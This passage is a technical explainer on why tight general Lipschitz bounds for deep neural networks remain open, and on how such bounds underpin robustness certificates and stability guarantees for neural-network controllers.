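# Estimating the Lipschitz constant of deep neural networks: why a tight general bound remains an open problem

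## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what would a tight general bound be?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input starts and whichever way it moves. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down this condition in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, and about ten years later used it to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

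A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets from data. Its Lipschitz constant measures how much its output can change, in the worst case, relative to the size of the change in its input. Control engineers use the constant to bound the gain of a controller that contains a network. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists this use among its motivations, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the routes to a stability proof. Almost every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but finding its value is difficult.

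For a function $f$, the definition is

$$L(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}$$

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The symbols $\|\cdot\|_\alpha$ and $\|\cdot\|_\beta$ stand for norms, which are ways of measuring the length of a list of numbers, one for inputs and one for outputs.

A function's Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the norm used to measure changes in its input. Take the function that adds up ten inputs. Under the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), its constant is √10, about 3.2. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, all ten entries can move by 1 at once and the constant is 10. If the norm is the sum of the absolute entries, the constant is 1. A bound can always be converted from one norm to another, but Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network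 Smoothness*, point out that the converted bound is loose and of little practical use. Converting between the Euclidean and largest-entry norms can loosen the bound by a factor of √n for n inputs, which is about 55 for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers.

A Lipschitz constant also depends on the region of inputs it covers. The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs inside a stated region. The function x² has no finite global constant, because it gets steeper without limit, but its local constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 2. A network's local constant never exceeds its global one and may be far smaller, which makes it attractive for a physical system that stays within a limited range of states. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that earlier efforts to scale up one leading family of methods had produced only global bounds, and it set out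 to compute local ones.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The most common textbook choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weight matrices $W_i$ and bias vectors $b_i$, a network with ℓ layers computes

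$$f(x) = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_i = \max(0,\; W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The last layer has no ReLU, and the layers before it go by the name of hidden layers.

At any given input each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The list of these states is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU acts as multiplication by 1 or by 0, and the whole network collapses into a single affine map $Mx + c$ with

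$$M = W_\ell D_{\ell-1} W_{\ell-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which neurons of layer i are on. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a flat-sided region. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of affine pieces that join without gaps.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, analyze a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The six neurons could have 2⁶ = 64 activation patterns, but only seven occur. Two of these occur on sets with no area, which leaves five proper regions. The function has only three distinct pieces across those regions: 0, −x and −y. These change by at most one unit per unit of Euclidean distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant is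 1.

The example also shows that the term "linear region" is ambiguous. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, which give counts of 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 for this network. For Lipschitz constants, it is convenient to define a region as a full-dimensional set of inputs that share one activation pattern, which gives five regions in the example. This definition excludes patterns that occur only along a line or at a point, whose slopes can be misleading.

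Three pieces are easy to check by hand, but larger networks can have far too many. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, a bound given in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026). With four inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ regions.

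Depth can do this even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses the tent function, ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1), which needs two neurons and, on the unit interval, rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 in the second half. Feeding one tent into another doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness, so a chain of n tents has 2ⁿ pieces, each 2⁻ⁿ wide with slope ±2ⁿ. Twenty tents use forty neurons and give more than a million pieces.

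### The constant as the largest slope

Because the network is affine on each region, we can find its Lipschitz constant by searching over regions instead of comparing all pairs of inputs. Within one region, the network computes $Mx + c$, so its outputs at x and y differ by $M(x-y)$. The ratio in the definition is then at most the operator norm of M, the largest factor by which M stretches any vector in the chosen norms. M is the network's Jacobian in that region, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. In the Euclidean case, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of M.

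Now take two inputs in different regions and draw the straight line between them. The line crosses finitely many regions. On each stretch the output moves by at most that region's norm times the length of the stretch, and the stretches add up to the distance between the inputs. So the total movement is at most the largest norm times that distance. In the other direction, any full-dimensional region has room for two points that lie along the direction its matrix stretches most, so some pair of inputs attains the largest norm. Together these give

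$$L(f) = \max_{\text{regions } R} \|M_R\|.$$

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state the Euclidean version for general networks, taking the supremum over all points where the Jacobian exists. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the result to arbitrary norms and multiple outputs. At a kink, where two regions meet, they use the generalized Jacobian, which consists of all weighted averages of the nearby Jacobians. The norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so *LipBaB* (2021) can leave the kinks out of its search.

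The argument requires the straight line between two points to stay inside the region of interest, which is why *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex domains. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, the two tips can be close together while the function, rising gradually around the bend, takes very different values at them. The largest slope is then smaller than the Lipschitz constant.

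When the network has a single output, M is just one row of numbers, the gradient, and the operator norm becomes the dual norm of the input norm:

$$\|z\|_* = \sup_{\|v\| \le 1} v^\top z.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the largest-entry and sum-of-absolute-entries norms are duals of each other. The gradient of the ten-input sum from earlier is a vector of ten ones, and the sum's three Lipschitz constants (3.2, 10 and 1) are the lengths of that vector in the three dual norms.

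### Two small networks

Two networks, each with one input and two neurons, can show where bounds go wrong. Network A is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Network B is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

Someone who did not recognise these functions might try all four combinations of on and off:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Slope of A | Slope of B | Inputs with this pattern |
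|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | none |
| on | off | 1 | 1 | x > 0 |
| off | on | −1 | 1 | x < 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | x = 0 only |

The largest absolute slope in the table is 1 for A and 2 for B. This is the formal Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm over all on/off patterns, including those that no input produces. For B, it is twice the true Lipschitz constant, because the pattern with slope 2 would require x and −x to both be positive.

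The formal constant is an upper bound on the true constant because it takes the maximum over a longer list that contains all the real regions. Wang and colleagues, who named it, let each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1 and show that, with one hidden layer, the values 0 and 1 are enough. They also note that most research on global constants studies the formal constant rather than the true one. A method could therefore compute the formal constant exactly and still return 2 for network B.

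The two quantities differ because of the biases, which do not appear in the product of matrices that defines M but do decide which patterns occur. Suppose we add a tiny positive bias ε to B's first neuron, so that B becomes ReLU(x + ε) − ReLU(−x). Between −ε and 0 both neurons are on, and the slope is 2. The output changes by at most ε anywhere, but the true constant jumps from 1 to 2. A method that ignores biases must give both networks the same bound, so the smallest bound it can guarantee for either is 2.

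Standard software can also compute the wrong slope for network B. Deep-learning libraries use the chain rule, which is only reliable for smooth functions, and they assign the ReLU a slope of 0 at zero. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, used this function to show that TensorFlow and PyTorch both returned a slope of 0 at x = 0, where the correct answer is 1. An underestimate at this one point does not change the maximum slope, but Jordan and Dimakis give another way of writing the identity, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch returns 2. Using that value in the formula for L would give the wrong constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this problem does not occur for networks in "general position", and that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights. B is an exception because both of its neurons switch at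 the same point.

### Why a guarantee needs an upper bound

There are two ways to be wrong about L, and they have very different consequences. Brau and colleagues give the standard robustness certificate for a classifier, a network that assigns a score to each class and picks the highest. In the Euclidean norm, no input change shorter than

$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

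can alter the choice. Say the scores differ by 1 and the true constant is 10. The certified distance is then 0.07. Putting in an upper bound of 100 shrinks it to 0.007, which is true but ten times weaker than it could be. Putting in an underestimate of 2 stretches it to 0.35, and now the certificate promises something that nobody has proved and that may well be false. Scaman and Virmaux prefer upper bounds for the same reason: only an upper bound ensures that the output stays within the stated limits.

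Sampling gives a lower bound. The constant must be at least as large as the slope between any two inputs, or at any point where the network is differentiable, but the network may be steeper elsewhere. For example, the one-neuron network 100 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9.5), with each input between 0 and 1, is nonzero only in one corner of the ten-dimensional cube, where the inputs add up to more than 9.5. There the output climbs from 0 to 50 with a Euclidean slope of about 316. The corner takes up (1/2)¹⁰/10! of the cube's volume, roughly one part in 3.7 billion. A million random samples would all miss it with a probability of about 99.97%, and the estimate would then be exactly zero. Simple hill-climbing wouldn't help much either, because the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and so doesn't indicate which direction leads to a steeper slope.

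Trained networks are not designed to hide their steep spots, so sampling often does much better than this. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how coarsely rounding the weights affects the smoothness of language models, brackets the constant between two figures. The upper figure is the product of the layers' constants, which the paper calls significantly loose. The lower figure comes from sampled gradients, and the paper considers it often more practical, although it reflects only specific points. The sampled figure seems reasonable for comparing two models, but not as the basis for a proof.

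### Three senses of "open"

A tight bound is close to the true constant, and the natural measure of tightness is the bound divided by that constant. This ratio is 1 for the formal constant on network A and 2 on network B. For most networks of practical size, nobody knows the true constant, so researchers divide by the best lower bound instead, which can make an upper bound look looser than it is. No particular ratio separates tight bounds from loose ones. A bound three times too high is good enough for a stability proof with a factor of three to spare, but not for one with no slack.

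"General" is vaguer than "tight" and can mean at least three things when people call the problem open. A method may be general in one sense but not in another.

The most demanding goal is an algorithm that takes any ReLU network and returns its exact Lipschitz constant in time polynomial in the network's size. Checking every region gives the exact constant, but the counts above show how much computation that can take. Scaman and Virmaux proved that exact computation is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. How the difficulty depends on the number of inputs was still listed as an open problem in 2025 at COLT, a learning-theory conference, and Froese and colleagues take up that question.

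A more practical aim is a guaranteed upper bound within a modest factor of the true constant for the large networks that people actually train, even if the method fails on contrived examples. Worst-case results do not settle whether this is possible, because trained networks may be easier than the worst case. The obvious obstacle is size. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) names scalability as the key limitation of its own method and of every other known method for verifying properties of networks, and describes its own as far from the scale of foundation models, the very large networks behind today's chatbots.

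The remaining sense of "general" is that the method works for every architecture. Most of the theory concerns plain ReLU networks like the ones above, but working systems also use convolutions, feedback loops and attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh some parts of their input against others. Brau and colleagues identify attention as the exception to the rule that standard layers produce a Lipschitz network, so with attention layers one has to check that a finite global constant exists before trying to bound it.

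## Why do guarantees for learned controllers depend on a Lipschitz bound?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for that system. A thermostat is a simple one, and the autopilot of a drone is a more complicated one. The numbers that describe the system at a given moment, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, make up its state. The controller reads the state and issues a command, the command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state, often many times a second. In discrete steps, this feedback loop is

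$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\, \pi(x_k)),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step k, f describes the physics and π is the controller.

If π is a neural network, its errors affect the states it later receives as inputs. An error that would be harmless in a single prediction can grow with each pass around the loop, and testing the network on a fixed set of examples doesn't reveal this. Control engineers therefore want a proof about the whole loop, and many such proofs require a bound on how much the network's output can change when the state changes.

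### Stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state that the loop does not leave, and it is convenient to choose coordinates that place it at zero. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. A region of attraction is a set of states where every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium. For example, in the loop $x_{k+1} = x_k^3$, a trajectory that starts at 0.9 continues to 0.73, 0.39 and 0.06, while one that starts at 1.1 continues to 1.33, 2.36 and 13.1. The states strictly between −1 and 1 form a region of attraction, and trajectories that start below −1 or above 1 diverge.

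Following trajectories one at a time can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) give the theorem for discrete steps in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. If v falls in one step from every state in a region around the equilibrium, except the equilibrium itself, then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Every level set {v ≤ c} that fits inside that region is a region of attraction, since a trajectory could only leave the level set if v rose. In the cubing example, v(x) = x² works because v(x³) = x⁶ is smaller than x² exactly when 0 < |x| < 1.

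A certified region can be smaller than the true one but must never extend beyond it. It can also be small for reasons unrelated to Lipschitz constants. For example, Richards and colleagues point out that a quadratic v has elliptical level sets, which fit badly inside a region of another shape.

### What continuity gives, and what it leaves open

Many physical models run in continuous time, where the control loop is a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$ for the rate of change of the state. If the right-hand side is continuous, at least one trajectory leaves each starting state, but there may be several. For example, if $\dot{x} = 2\sqrt{|x|}$ and $x(0) = 0$, the state can stay at 0 forever, follow $t^2$, or stay at 0 for any length of time and then start to grow. Standard stability proofs assume that the model predicts only one trajectory from each starting state.

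By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, Lipschitz continuity rules this out. If the equation's right-hand side has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two trajectories grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, so after time t it is at most $e^{Lt}$ times the initial distance. If both trajectories start at the same point, the initial distance is zero, so they never separate. This argument does not apply to the square root because its slope at zero is infinite.

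Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, note that local Lipschitz continuity is enough for trajectories to exist and be unique for a short time. Any finite constant will do, so a ReLU network always meets this condition, even if its constant is 3 billion.

The same inequality shows why the other guarantees depend on the value of the bound. If two trajectories start 0.001 apart and L is 3, they are at most about 0.4 apart after two seconds. With a bound of 6, the guaranteed distance is 163, which is useless for almost any purpose. Proving stability also requires numerical bounds, because it means comparing how fast the physics and the controller can push the state away with how fast they bring it back.

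### Small gain

The simplest such comparison uses a system whose state is one number:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,\pi(x_k), \qquad \pi(0) = 0.$$

Because π(0) = 0, the size of the command is the distance between π(x) and π(0), which is at most L|x|. Therefore

$$|x_{k+1}| \le |a|\,|x_k| + |b|\,|\pi(x_k) - \pi(0)| \le (|a| + |b|L)\,|x_k|.$$

If |a| + |b|L is below 1, each step multiplies the state's magnitude by at most that factor, so the state converges to zero from any starting point. This is called a small-gain argument because the gain around the feedback loop is less than 1.

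Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.4, and the controller is network B from the previous section, which computes π(x) = x indirectly. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, so the factor is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the loop is stable. But B's formal constant is 2. A method that returns 2 as the bound gives a factor of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the proof fails even though the loop is stable. The proof works only if the bound is below 1.25.

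A loose bound weakens the guarantee even when it is below the cut-off. With a bound of 1.2, the factor is 0.98, so the proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the deviation halves within 35 steps. With the true constant, the proof guarantees this within seven steps.

This test can reject a stable loop even when L is known exactly, because taking absolute values removes the sign of the command. A controller that pushes the state back then gets the same result as one that pushes it further out. Let a = 1.2, so that the state grows without control, and let b = 0.4 and π(x) = −x. The loop is $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k$, which is stable, but it fails the test for any value of L because |a| alone exceeds 1. The usual remedy is to split the controller into a linear part Kx, whose effect engineers can calculate exactly, and a network that adds a correction. With K = −2, the linear part reduces a to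 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Any correction network with a Lipschitz constant below (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5 then keeps the loop stable.

### The largest constant a controller may have

Talukder and Kumar apply this split to nonlinear systems with several states and with physical parameters that vary within known limits. They look for a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where P is a matrix, and derive a matrix inequality that contains P, K and L². Given K and L, a convex solver can search for a suitable P. If it finds one, every correction network that outputs zero at the equilibrium and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L gives a stable loop for every allowed variation of the parameters. The result doesn't otherwise depend on the network's weights or activation function.

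To find how large L can be, the algorithm starts with L = 0, which leaves a purely linear controller, and a safe region containing only the equilibrium. Each round raises L and enlarges the region by a fixed amount. Searching for K and P together is not a convex problem, so the algorithm first searches for a new K with P fixed, then for a new P with K fixed. It stops when either search fails or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

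The example is a two-state nonlinear system in which one coefficient varies by up to 5% and another by up to 10%. The algorithm completed all 20 rounds and returned L = 1.1, measured in the largest-entry norm. With the chosen step size, 20 rounds can't reach a value above 1.1, so the run shows that 1.1 is permissible but doesn't rule out larger values such as 1.2.

Talukder and Kumar then trained a correction network with five hidden neurons and shrank its weights whenever its estimated Lipschitz constant exceeded 1.1. The finished network had a bound of 0.82. They print the weights, so readers can check how tight this bound is. The network's slope at the equilibrium is 0.21, and no combination of neuron slopes between 0 and 1 gives more than 0.28, so the true constant lies between those two values. The bound is therefore about three to four times too high, even for five neurons. The overestimate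 did no harm because the limit was 1.1, but with a limit of 0.5 the training procedure would have shrunk the weights of a network that was already safe.

The network helped only modestly in this case. Over 40 simulated runs, the whole controller's median score was 4.9% better than that of a standard linear controller, though the linear controller had no certified region.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, lists three ways to find the permissible Lipschitz constant: a small-gain analysis, a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation over matrices, which is what Talukder and Kumar solve), and sliding mode control, which drives the state onto a chosen surface and holds it there. An engineer can then estimate the constant of a trained network and retrain until the estimate is within the limit, or make the training procedure enforce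 the limit. Either way, the result meets the strongest of the review's three levels of safety, in which the guarantee always holds, not just with high probability.

Brunke and colleagues also note that these methods often rely on special structure in the physics. Some require the command to enter the equations linearly, and others require a linear system plus a bounded nonlinear remainder. They leave open how to extend the idea to more general robots. A walking robot, for example, doesn't have continuous dynamics, because its speed jumps each time a foot hits the ground. For such systems, even an engineer who knew the network's Lipschitz constant exactly would have no limit to compare it with.

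### Checking a Lyapunov function on a grid

Another approach, which needs less structure, is to choose a candidate v and have a computer check that it falls in one step. But v must fall from every state in the region, and the computer can check only finitely many. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, check the states on a grid and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points.

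Let Δv(x) = v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) be the change in v over one step, and suppose that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, in the norm that sums absolute entries. Moving from the grid point to the state in the gap has these effects:

- The command changes by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so state and command together change by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$.
- The next state changes by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, where $L_f$ is the constant of the physics.
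- The value of v at the next state changes by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and its value at the current state by at most $L_v\tau$.

Adding the last two gives a constant for Δv,

$$L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

So if Δv is below $-L_{\Delta v}\tau$ at every grid point, it is negative everywhere between the grid points too. The required safety margin is $L_{\Delta v}\tau$.

If v falls by at least m at every grid point, τ has to be smaller than $m/L_{\Delta v}$, and the number of grid points grows in proportion to $(L_{\Delta v}/m)^d$, where d is the number of state variables. If the bound on $L_{\Delta v}$ is ten times too large, the grid must be ten times finer along every axis. That means 100 times as many points for a pendulum with two state variables, and 10,000 times as many for a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. For the pole and cart, a grid with 100 points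 per axis would grow from 100 million points to a trillion. A drone with twelve state variables would need 10¹² times as many points.

An error in the network's constant alone increases the number of grid points less, because $L_\pi$ is only one part of $L_{\Delta v}$. If $L_v$ and $L_f$ are both 1, the true $L_\pi$ is 1 and the bound is 10, then $L_{\Delta v}$ goes from 3 to 12, and the four-dimensional grid needs 256 times as many points. This advantage nearly disappears when the controller is steep. If $L_\pi$ is 100 and the bound is 1,000, the grid needs about 9,300 times as many points.

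The decrease in v shrinks to zero near the equilibrium, so no fixed grid can pass the test there. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an initial controller that stabilises a small set of states, and the certified region expands from that set.

They also don't know f completely, so they learn the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error band with each prediction. They require v to fall even at the unfavourable end of the band. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability. In their experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons controlled a simulated pendulum. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

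In the experiment, the authors fixed the width of the error band, which weakens the theorem because the high-probability guarantee then holds for each state separately, not for all states together. They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant of v with local ones, which doesn't affect the guarantee and, they report, greatly sped up exploration. They describe their estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant as conservative and say that systems with more dimensions would need a grid that adapts its spacing.

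### Bounding the error of learned dynamics

A neural network can also model the system being controlled. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues train one network, φ, to imitate the unknown dynamics f. They then train a second network to supply a controller and a Lyapunov function for φ. The stability proof must also hold for f, so they need a bound on how far φ and f can differ at states and commands that are not in the data.

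Let z be any pair of state and command, let z′ be the nearest sample, at most δ away, and let α be the largest error at any sample. Going from f(z) to φ(z) by way of the sample gives

$$\|f(z)-\phi(z)\| \le \underbrace{K_f\,\delta}_{f(z)\text{ to }f(z')} + \underbrace{\alpha}_{f(z')\text{ to }\phi(z')} + \underbrace{K_\phi\,\delta}_{\phi(z')\text{ to }\phi(z)},$$

where $K_f$ and $K_\phi$ are Lipschitz constants. If the gradient of v is never longer than M, the rates at which v changes under f and under φ differ by at most M times this sum. So it is enough that v falls under φ at a rate of at least β, with β larger than M times the sum. An automated solver checks that condition everywhere except in a small ball around the equilibrium, where a linear controller takes care of stability.

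For a wheeled vehicle that follows a path, the figures were $K_f$ < 45, $K_\phi$ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007, M = 4.43 and β = 0.1. The error bound is then 153 × 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223, just below the permitted error of 0.1/4.43 = 0.0226. With everything else unchanged, the proof would have failed at $K_\phi$ = 111. Zhou and colleagues obtained the 108 from LipSDP, one of the tighter methods available. A bound twice as high would have forced them to sample more densely or require v to fall faster.

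The Lipschitz bound for the network φ is more than twice the bound for the system f that it approximates. We can't tell from these figures whether φ is really that steep or the bound is loose. A more basic weakness is that the method assumes $K_f$ is known, even though f is supposed to be unknown. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on low-dimensional systems.

In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) tested a learned model on a flying drone. A drone close to the ground flies through its own deflected airflow, which standard models describe poorly. The team trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict the resulting force from height, velocity, attitude and motor commands, and designed a controller that subtracts the prediction. Their analysis uses the network's Lipschitz constant $L_a$ twice.

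The force depends on the motor commands, which the controller has to calculate. The controller solves this circular problem by iteration, feeding the previous command into the network to get the next one. Each iteration multiplies any discrepancy by at most $\sigma(B_0^{-1})L_a$, where $\sigma(B_0^{-1})$ is the spectral norm of the matrix that converts forces into motor commands. If this product is below 1, the iterations converge to a single command, by the same reasoning as in the small-gain example.

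The other use concerns tracking. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the controller's feedback gain, ε the largest prediction error, and ρ a number that limits how much the command changes between steps relative to the tracking error. If λ exceeds $L_a\rho$, the combined error in position and velocity shrinks exponentially until it is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda - L_a\rho}.$$

Suppose λ is 2 and the true $L_a\rho$ is 0.5. The limit is then ε/1.5. If the bound on $L_a$ is three times too high, the limit becomes ε/0.5, which is three times larger. If the bound is four times too high, there is no guarantee. Shi and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights during training so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value. They therefore don't need to estimate the constant of the finished network. However, they assume a finite ε instead of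 deriving one, which was the step Zhou and colleagues worked hardest on.

In the flights, the learned model cut the height error on landing from 0.13 m to zero and reduced sideways drift by up to 90%, compared with the same kind of controller without the network. On an elliptical course that passed close over a table, where the airflow changes abruptly at the edge, the height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. Shi and colleagues report that without spectral normalisation the controller could issue unexpected commands and crash the drone. This is good evidence that an unconstrained network can be dangerous, though they don't say how many flights went wrong this way. A crash also doesn't show how close the theorem's limit on $L_a$ is to the value at which the controller starts to fail.

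### What the bound costs in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses Lipschitz bounds, and some of it quantifies their drawbacks. Several of these papers concern model predictive control. At every step, the controller solves an optimisation problem to plan a few moves ahead, then carries out the first move. This can be too slow for fast systems, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz continuity to certify that the imitation stays within a set error, so that the original controller's safety and stability guarantees still apply. As in the calculation by Zhou and colleagues, a looser Lipschitz bound should require denser samples or a smaller permitted error at each sample.

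*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows how much a crude Lipschitz constant can weaken a guarantee. Because the network never imitates the controller perfectly, the state settles into a small set around the equilibrium instead of reaching it exactly. The older analysis used a global Lipschitz constant for the controller's value function, which serves as the Lyapunov function, and bounded the set's size in proportion to the square root of the imitation error. The paper replaces the global constant with one proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, which makes the bound proportional to the error itself. For an error of 0.0001, the bound falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. The network is the same in both cases. The bound is tighter because the new constant accounts for the flatness of the value function near the equilibrium.

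Limiting the steepness of a learned Lyapunov function can also pay off directly. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) varies the Lipschitz limit built into such a function for a pendulum:

| Lipschitz limit | Area of certified region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,511 |
| 2 | 558 |
| 4 | 494 |
| 8 | 464 |
| 16 | 232 |

The strictest limit gave a certified region more than six times as large as the loosest did, apparently because it made the level sets rounder. The exact areas may not mean much because these runs used a single random seed, but the strictest limit also did best on a second system. According to the paper, too strict a limit can make training fail because the network can no longer represent a valid Lyapunov function. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also fixes the limit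 in advance, by building the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input and then scaling the result.

Some authors object mainly to the computation needed to find a Lipschitz bound. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025), on controllers that update only when an event triggers them, objects to Talukder and Kumar's approach because it needs an extra step to find the network's bound. The paper considers this step a burden for large networks and uses a different stability condition.

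Occasionally the controller's constant drops out altogether. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop "difficult to capture" and shows that its own proof can do without it. The proof compares a noisy trajectory X with a noise-free one x that receives the same commands. In the linear case,

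$$X_{t+1} = AX_t + Bu(X_t) + w_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu(X_t),$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves $A(X_t - x_t) + w_t$. The command cancels, however steep the controller is. This only limits how far noise can spread the two trajectories apart, so the controller's constraints still have to keep the noise-free one far enough inside the safe region.

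## How is the simplest bound computed, and why is it loose?

A network is a chain of simple functions, and the simplest bound multiplies their Lipschitz constants. If f can at most triple a distance and g can at most double it, the combined function g(f(x)) has a constant of at most 6. In general,

$$L(g \circ f) \le L(g)\,L(f).$$

In a feedforward network, each affine map $W_i h + b_i$ has the constant $\|W_i\|$, because the bias cancels when we subtract one output from another. A layer of ReLUs has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying along the chain gives the product bound,

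$$L(f) \le \|W_\ell\|\,\|W_{\ell-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|.$$

The bound goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier gets wrong. They computed the norms of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which ranged from 2.75 to 11. None looks extreme alone, but their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove they exist. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product of the layer norms the "trivial bound".

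Other activation functions have their own Lipschitz constants. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, has a constant of 1/4. Scaman and Virmaux list it as 1, a common error that Luo and colleagues correct. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it makes the bound larger by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

### Power iteration

In the largest-entry norm, a matrix's norm is its largest row sum of absolute values, which takes one pass over the entries. The Euclidean case needs the spectral norm, and the usual way to find it is power iteration:

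1. Pick a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute $W^\top W v$.
3. Divide the result by its length, and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return $\|Wv\|$.

This works because W stretches a set of perpendicular directions, its right singular vectors, each by its own singular value. Every round multiplies the part of v along each direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually aligns with the most-stretched direction. Scaman and Virmaux obtain $W^\top W v$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wv\|^2$. Deep-learning software computes this gradient automatically, so they never have to write out the matrix, which can be enormous for a convolution.

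The estimate approaches the norm from below, because a vector of length 1 can't be stretched by more than the norm. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. If the starting vector is roughly (0.01, 1), which is close to the direction the matrix doesn't stretch, the estimate is 1.000 at the start, 1.002 after one round and 1.04 after two, then 1.37, 1.90 and 1.99. A program that stops when the estimate barely changes could quit after the first round and return about half the true norm.

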